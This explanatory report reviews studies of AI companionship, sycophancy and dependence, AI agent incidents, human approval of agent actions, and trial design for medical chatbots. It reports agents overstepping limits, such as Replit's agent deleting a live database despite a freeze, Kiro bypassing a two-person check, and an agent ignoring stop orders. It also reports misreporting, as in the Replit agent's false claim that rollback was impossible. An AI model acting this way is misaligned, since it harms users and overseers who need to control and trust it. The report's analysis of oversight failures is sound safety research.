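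The first version of the paper reported some effects of voice and topic, but the revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as a bereavement, may have increased both loneliness and use. News stories can easily misreport this result as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

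In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly, by altering the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B. This produced five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version and to either personal topics or politics, and had them talk to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

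The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first seven measures use a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
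| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. A company that tested both for a day would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm version a month later. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was moderately warm by this measure.

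Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. They measured "wanting" by how sad people were when conversations ended, and "liking" by how engaging and likeable people found the AI. 23% of participants fitted the pattern, but everyone was sorted into one of four groups by how their ratings changed, so random variation alone could have put many people in this group.

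The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. The pattern affected one more person for every 23 assigned to a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed personal topics, it affected one more for every 11. However, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, those with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so.

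Participants who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Discussing politics may have helped, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the personal conversations did harm. People in a separate study who talked to the AI only once ended the month with about the same emotional health as those who discussed personal topics, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

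The researchers who tested preferences for sycophantic AI also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than for people with the neutral AI, on a seven-point scale. People with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

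These effects are modest, and unlike many commercial products, the AI kept no memory between conversations. The comparison is with a neutral AI, so it shows the effect of flattery but doesn't show whether people would have been better off without any AI.

Researchers have followed users for longer, but without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Almost two-thirds did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

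### How often do users hand over their judgement?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than using surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to report. To avoid having to read private messages, the researchers used Claude models to check for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

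The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

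In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages with few changes, and some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%.

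These rates are so low that small classification errors matter. If the classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level on a four-level scale. But a "mild" case labelled "moderate" is also within one level, and that error would add the case to the 8%.

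Sharma and colleagues regard their estimates of actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so. Logs also don't show whether someone sent a message the AI helped write, talked it over with a friend first or would have written something worse alone. The researchers could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for one script in December had been asking for them all year.

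The researchers also looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for these problems received more thumbs-up ratings than average, the same kind of signal that helped mislead OpenAI. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models changed or different people started giving feedback.

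### Harmful dependence or useful support?

Peart and colleagues describe a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

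In experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a longer period, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with another person, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

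A chatbot's purpose may matter. The same review reports that college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better emotional and general well-being than students without it. This appears to be the randomized trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which tested an app that combines short conversations with exercises based on well-being research. Students knew whether they had the app, so their expectations may explain part of the benefit.

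General-purpose advice has done less well. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 participants in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. Even when the problem was severe and the advice was high-stakes, 60% followed it, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

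Amount of use is a poor way to tell harmful dependence from useful support. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness among companion chatbot users. It also identified "Fulfilled Dependent Users", a group who scored high for problematic use. An evaluator who looked only at that score might try to stop these people from using something they value.

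Wanting the AI more while liking it less is a more specific warning sign, but it isn't conclusive either. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows. Suppose two people talk to a chatbot every evening and would miss it equally. One uses it to rehearse difficult conversations and then calls her sister, while the other has stopped calling his. A researcher might not be able to tell them apart from conversation logs or an attachment questionnaire, and would have to ask about the rest of their lives. Counting the hours they spend with other people would not always be enough. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed that time less.

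## Does human approval make an AI agent safe?

Human approval makes an AI agent safer only if people reject its dangerous requests, and they often don't. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands that appeared in their approval prompts. Approval probably works better when only the user can answer the question, such as whether to spend the money.

Approval matters more for agents than for chatbots because a chatbot's bad advice usually does no harm until someone follows it. An agent can delete a file or buy something itself, so the user may see the error only after it has taken effect. The person harmed may never have used the agent. In one incident, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

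### Twelve kinds of failure

The gym case is one of 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected from two public databases of AI incidents for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They searched the 3,754 records that the databases held in June 2026 for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 that involved no agent, no actual failure, or no failure in the interaction between an agent and people.

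They checked 280 of the records the search had not picked out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the databases would contain about 230 more relevant incidents, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

The team developed those categories from the incidents over more than sixteen rounds of revision and grouped them by stage. Failures "during interaction" occur while the agent is working, failures "when wrong" concern noticing and correcting an error, and failures "over time" develop with repeated use. One incident can fall under several failure categories. The researchers also coded each incident by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each of the agent's actions, while at high autonomy, the agent makes and carries out decisions and the user delegates, approves or observes.

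| Stage | Failure | Low | High | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role | 63 | 25 | An AI support agent called "Sam" invented a company policy, which customers took as official |
| | Unclear source | 184 | 40 | ChatGPT attributed invented articles to real Guardian reporters |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | A user couldn't see which files Claude Cowork was deleting, and about 15 years of family photos disappeared |
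| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | A man couldn't stop his Alexa playing loud music at 2 am, so police unplugged it |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen |
| When wrong | Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | Lovable's agent wrote a faulty access check that went into more than 170 apps |
| | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
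| | Failed intervention | 25 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive, bypassing the recycle bin |
| Over time | Drift | 43 | 13 | Customers talked a Claude vending agent into giving away stock until the business went broke |
| | Overextended authority | 16 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's access to bypass a two-person check |
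| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver using Autopilot had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of 37 minutes |

All 12 failures arose at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. An unnoticed error in a chatbot's report stays there until someone uses the report, whereas an agent can build on the error in its next steps. A false statement can in principle be corrected, but an agent may have deleted what the user needs to reverse its action.

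The finding that high autonomy required no new category is weaker than it sounds. About two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, and the researchers acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories. They also define an agent broadly enough to include Microsoft's Tay and Bing chatbots, which did little beyond exchanging messages with users.

### Why incident records can't give failure rates

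To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many times people used the system. Suppose two agents each have 20 reported incidents, but one has completed 10,000 tasks and the other 10 million. The first fails once in 500 tasks and the second once in 500,000, but an incident database would show 20 incidents for each.

The incident counts are also unreliable, because journalists favour severe failures and familiar consumer products, and companies rarely publicise the errors they catch internally. The high-autonomy incidents fall mostly in the later years of the 2016–2026 record, so comparing them with the others partly compares new systems with old ones. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. Of the 60 cases with no time to intervene, 54 were at high autonomy, which fits their explanation but does not show how much more often agents cause such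 cases.

Their main conclusion, which needs similar caution, is that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent, and that the same model can fail differently in different setups. This is plausible, but no two incidents in the collection involve both the same model and the same task. The researchers propose an experiment that would keep both constant. Readers also can't tell from the records whether approval steps help, because the high-autonomy group includes both agents that had a user's approval and agents that only reported afterwards.

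### What happened at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Tom's Hardware, he had told it to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Wang and colleagues' four questions help to separate the different things that went wrong.

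Lemkin knew he had ordered a freeze, but he probably did not know that the agent could still break it. A model can fail to follow a prohibition in a prompt, but restricting the agent's access would have blocked the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that deleting production data from development "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that the company then introduced automatic separation of development and production databases.

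He found out about the deletion after it had happened. He had told the agent to ask first, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction, so he had no chance to refuse.

Lemkin could undo quite a lot of what the agent had done. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and at first he believed it. Fortune says he then recovered the data manually, while a passage from Fast Company quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he knows now.

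A test without users could have revealed the deletion and the false statement about the rollback, but not whether a user would believe the statement and give up on recoverable data. A product should therefore show the recovery options itself instead of leaving the agent to describe them.

The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which many reports repeated, is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent gave it afterward, in reply to questions accusing it of acting without permission. Afolabi and colleagues also found that models' explanations often leave out what influenced an answer.

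### How often do people approve?

A prompt that blocked the agent until the user answered would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

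Such a high approval rate can't by itself show that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. An evaluator has to know which requests were dangerous to tell these two people apart.

Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers provides that information. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Approving the command had no effect, since only the displayed text had changed. The company also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead.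 The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Also requiring a tester's approval would have stopped only six more. The testers' overreliance rate, as the term is used for reliance on advice, was 86%.

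The testers also did worse in long sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Bainbridge would have expected this of people monitoring a display on which little happens. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

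The testers had less to lose than developers protecting their own code and their company's data, and Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The experiment is still much better evidence than Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and because the comparison included only flagged sessions, flagging more harmless auto-mode sessions would be enough to lower the auto-mode percentage.

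### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750. The interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

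Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users who step in when something seems unusual. That may be a better use of their attention than approving every command. But users who have switched off approval prompts can object only by interrupting, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. The group of experienced users also leaves out people who tried the agent and gave up. Anthropic cautions, in a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default and some users may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves.

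Interrupting an agent works only if there is time and the stop command takes effect. The Cursor agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to stop it. The user whose OpenClaw agent was deleting her emails noticed the problem and repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to reach her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She worked on AI alignment at Meta, so her failure to stop it sooner was probably not due to a lack of expertise.

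### Automation bias and Article 14

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, can occur even when a person has little trust in the machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical air traffic controller who has no time to understand an AI's recommendation. The controller may start ignoring the system or may follow it anyway, and a reminder not to trust it too much would not give the controller more time.

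The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
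- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities correspond fairly closely to knowing, seeing, stopping and undoing. The law requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. The article also requires oversight to be effective, so a company that trained its staff to be aware of automation bias would probably still fall short if its reviewers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

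For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch 25%. A two-person check also fails if the agent can bypass it. In the Kiro incident, the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the second approval, and it took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

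None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws. EU legislators postponed both dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. General coding agents are not on the Annex III list, so Article 14 would probably not have covered Replit's agent.

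### Safe, or unable to act?

An approval step also depends on the agent asking at the right moment. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with agents that operate a phone. In one example, a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. An agent that hasn't understood the screen might instead tap somewhere irrelevant. No payment goes through, so a test that measures only harm would score it the same as an agent that asked.

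The researchers, mostly at Tencent, collected 700 moments like this from real phone sessions in more than 130 apps. They gave eight agents the user's request, the recent history and the current screen, and classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or not useful. The table shows five of the agents on the 684 cases that the researchers could score automatically. "Harmless" includes both safe actions and those that were not useful.

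| | Harmless | Safe | Unsafe | Not useful | Safe, when the action was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 58.5% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini when judged by the harmless rate, but Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often. A new version of AutoGLM that was better at reading screens might no longer be harmless.

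Removing the screenshots from 200 cases had the opposite effect. The average share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. The agents could no longer see what they were doing, and a test that counted only unsafe actions would have shown an improvement.

Some of the "useless" actions may have been sensible, since a cautious person might also leave the subscription page. Tang and colleagues found 98 answers in this category in which the agent had asked the user for help, and counting them as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 points. They did not check for every other reasonable action. The cases came only from Chinese Android apps. Each case ended after one action, so the results can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake.

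The benchmark's tests also end before the user replies. When the safe action is to ask, the agent gets full credit for asking, but a wrong payment still goes through if the user approves it without reading. To judge whether the phone is safe to use, an evaluator would have to measure both how often the agent asks and how users respond.

### Where approval works

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of requests for permission. They may have disliked a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous one. But users are well placed to judge from a plan whether the agent has understood what they want, while judging a command may require technical knowledge and an understanding of everything the agent has done so far.

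In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history, and the user could have confirmed this by answering one question.

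This is a good reason to show users fewer but more important prompts. In the same set of tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. At those error rates, the classifier would flag about four ordinary actions and four dangerous ones, and miss the fifth. A user who reviewed only the flagged actions would see about eight prompts instead of 1,000, and about half would be for dangerous actions.

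Anthropic has tested the classifier, but it doesn't appear to have tested how well people judge the few approval requests they still receive. When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer method, and sometimes asks the user for approval. If users approved those requests as readily as the testers did, they would undo much of the benefit. For some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March, it also conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully.

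Making actions reversible reduces the number of decisions people have to get right in advance. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because developers can review the changes later using version control, which keeps earlier versions. This works only if the agent can't also destroy the earlier versions. The Cursor agent deleted the backups along with the database, using an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete production data.

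Previews are another option. After the Lemkin incident, Replit said it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything. Neither company appears to have published a controlled test of whether previews or reversible actions reduce harm to users, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work and on incidents they might have prevented.

Even a careful user can't consent on behalf of someone else. A user asked to approve a test of the gym's booking system would not have learned from the prompt that another member might lose a place. Whatever the user approved, the gym could have prevented that loss by blocking members' accounts from changing other members' bookings.

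## How can a test include real users and real settings?

A test can include real users by randomly assigning people to use an AI system or an alternative and comparing what they decide. A developer can include the real setting by introducing the system there under close supervision, then reducing the supervision as evidence accumulates. Both methods can detect common errors, but neither can rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses, so someone has to keep looking for rare harms after release.

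### What medical-device makers already do

Makers of medical devices have long tested how people use their products as well as whether the products work. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the process. The maker first identifies the critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. It tries early designs on small groups of users and fixes the problems they run into. People who resemble the intended users then carry out the critical tasks with the final design, in realistic conditions and with the instructions and training real users would get. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask the participants what went wrong.

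For example, someone using an insulin pen might dial the right dose but pull the needle out too early, and so receive too little insulin even though the pen worked properly. A laboratory test of the pen would not reveal this problem.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects 20% of users, a group of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one affected person. The chance falls to 79% for a problem that affects 10% of users, and to 14% for one that affects 1%. A test this small can usually find common problems but can't measure how common they are.

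Using an advice chatbot also involves critical tasks: the user has to mention the symptoms that matter, answer the chatbot's questions, notice any emergency advice and act on it. A test with fifteen people would probably have exposed several of the failures that Bean and colleagues found in their much larger trial. A small test is therefore an inexpensive first step, but a claim about safety needs a larger one because a chatbot's answers vary, unlike the behavior of an insulin pen.

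### Designing a trial of an advice chatbot

Suppose a national health service wants to put a chatbot on its website to advise adults with new symptoms on where to seek care. It first has to state a claim that a trial could prove wrong. For example, it could claim that adults who use version 3 of the chatbot choose the right level of care about as often as people who use their usual sources, and are no more likely to stay at home during an emergency. "The chatbot gives safe advice" would be too vague. The health service also has to decide how large a difference it would tolerate, which is a judgement about people's health that a statistician can't make for it.

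The participants should resemble the people who will use the website, including those who are older, read slowly or have only a phone. The health service could draw the test situations from records of calls to its telephone advice line. A random sample of calls would contain few emergencies, so the researchers should add more emergencies, of many different kinds, and report those results separately. The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health came from only two cases, and adding more participants would not have made the result apply more generally.

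Participants can safely act out a written case, and the researchers know the right answer. People with real symptoms behave more naturally, but nobody knows the right answer at the start, and bad advice could hurt them. It makes sense to run the randomised trial with written cases first, then move to supervised use by patients if the results are good enough.

The right comparison depends on the decision the health service faces. If it is considering whether to offer a chatbot, the control group should use whatever they would normally use at home. If it already has a symptom checker, it should compare the chatbot with that. A control group with no help would show whether the chatbot adds anything to people's own judgement, but few people with an internet connection are in that position. What people normally use also changes. Many in the control group may now ask a commercial chatbot, and the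 test could then find no difference because both groups used similar systems. The researchers should therefore record which sources the control group uses.

The main outcome should be the participant's decision. Researchers should count overcautious and undercautious decisions separately, because undercautious ones can be fatal, while overcautious ones mostly waste time. They should also save the conversations to check whether the chatbot gave the wrong advice or the user didn't follow the right advice. Participants' satisfaction is worth recording, but researchers should not use it to judge whether the chatbot is safe. In the later study with real patients, they would need to record where people actually went and what clinicians found.

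Before anyone takes part, the researchers should publish their main outcome, the number of participants, the groups they will examine separately and the result that would count as failure. They should also say how the analysis will treat people who give up halfway. If it leaves out users who abandon the chatbot in frustration, the chatbot will look better than it is. The safest rule is to keep everyone in their assigned group and ask even those who gave up what they would do. The plan should also cover model updates, because a trial that starts with one model and finishes with another doesn't give a clear result for either.

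### How many people does it take?

Suppose that 45% of people choose correctly with their usual sources, and that the health service wants to know if the chatbot lowers this to 35%. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the chatbot made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance that the trial detects the fall if it is real. With these rates:

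n = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 373

A trial with only 100 people in each group would have about a 30% chance of detecting the same fall. The numbers grow quickly as the difference shrinks or the event becomes rarer:

| Aim of the trial | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall in correct decisions from 45% to 35% | 373 |
| Detect a fall from 45% to 40% | 1,531 |
| Show that the chatbot is less than 10 points worse, if both rates are really 45% | 389 |
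| Show that it is less than 5 points worse, if both rates are really 45% | 1,555 |
| Detect a rise in a serious error from 2% to 4% | 1,139 |
| Detect a rise in a serious error from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,508 |

The third and fourth rows are for a non-inferiority trial, which suits a safety claim better than an ordinary trial does. An ordinary trial may find no significant difference because it was too small to detect one. In a non-inferiority trial, the chatbot passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the health service said it would tolerate.

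These figures assume one decision per person. If each participant works through two cases, the answers are not fully independent, because someone who misreads the chatbot once may do so again. If 15% of participants drop out without answering, the researchers have to recruit 439 people per group to end up with 373. To detect a ten-point fall among people who aren't fluent in the website's language, they need 373 such people in each group. If these people make up a tenth of users, a random sample would need about 3,730 people per group, so it is cheaper to recruit non-fluent users deliberately.

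The arithmetic is different for harms so rare that the trial may not see any. Suppose that each use causes harm with probability p. The chance of n independent uses without harm is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.8%, or 1 in 124, after 373 uses without harm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the health service would need about 30,000 uses without harm. If one harm occurred, it would need about 47,000 uses. If the follow-up detects only half of all harms, 30,000 uses with no harm detected would show only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000.

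Written cases can't solve this problem, because nobody can write 30,000 realistic emergencies, and an actor who makes the wrong choice isn't harmed by it. Doctors could in principle supervise 30,000 real conversations, but at half an hour each, that would take 15,000 hours of their time.

### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a small supervised study of this kind by researchers at Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients talked to AMIE, a medical chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor or nurse practitioner, who received a transcript and a summary.

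A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to step in under any of four conditions:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- serious emotional distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. The study paused after the first ten patients so that hospital staff could check the transcripts and the supervision. They made no changes, and the study continued.

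None of the conversations met the conditions for stopping, but supervisors made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's mistake in treating a past operation as upcoming. The first two remarks suggest that some doctors wanted a little more safety checking than AMIE had provided, even though they did not consider the conversations dangerous.

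Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's diagnoses read each patient's records eight weeks later and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Their diagnosis was among AMIE's suggestions for 90% of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, and was AMIE's top suggestion for 56%. Physicians who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective.

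Part of the 90% may be circular. For 52 of the patients, the final diagnosis was not based on any test, and most clinicians had been able to read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. If a clinician adopted a wrong suggestion, AMIE could have been scored as correct. For the other 46 patients, a laboratory test, scan or other investigation confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

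Brodeur and colleagues conclude that this use of AMIE is "safe and feasible", but the study supports "feasible" much better than "safe". By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow. With no stops in 50 conversations, the true rate for each model could be as high as about 6%.

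The study also left out the most dangerous situations. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant or had booked about their mental health. It therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, the main question about ChatGPT Health. Two patients still raised an excluded concern during their conversations, because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they wanted to discuss. Such patients would regularly use a public chatbot, which could not send them back to a research coordinator.

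The study had no control group, so it also can't show whether using AMIE made patients better off. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. When they had read it, they said in 57% of cases that it had definitely or probably changed what they did, but the study didn't measure whether the change helped.

The study found practical problems that would not have appeared in a simulation. Twelve of the 114 people who started could not finish because of technical faults or departures from the study procedure. Supervisors had to help many patients with microphones and screen sharing. The microphones and screen sharing were part of the supervision, so an unsupervised product would avoid some of these problems, but it would also lack the doctor who corrected AMIE's mistakes.

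### Reducing supervision in stages

A developer can't keep a doctor in every conversation indefinitely, so it needs a schedule for reducing supervision. Suppose that an AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, and that a physician supervises it in three stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101–500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
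| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

The developer could also let the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This would limit the damage from a mistake the physician misses, even before there is any evidence about error rates.

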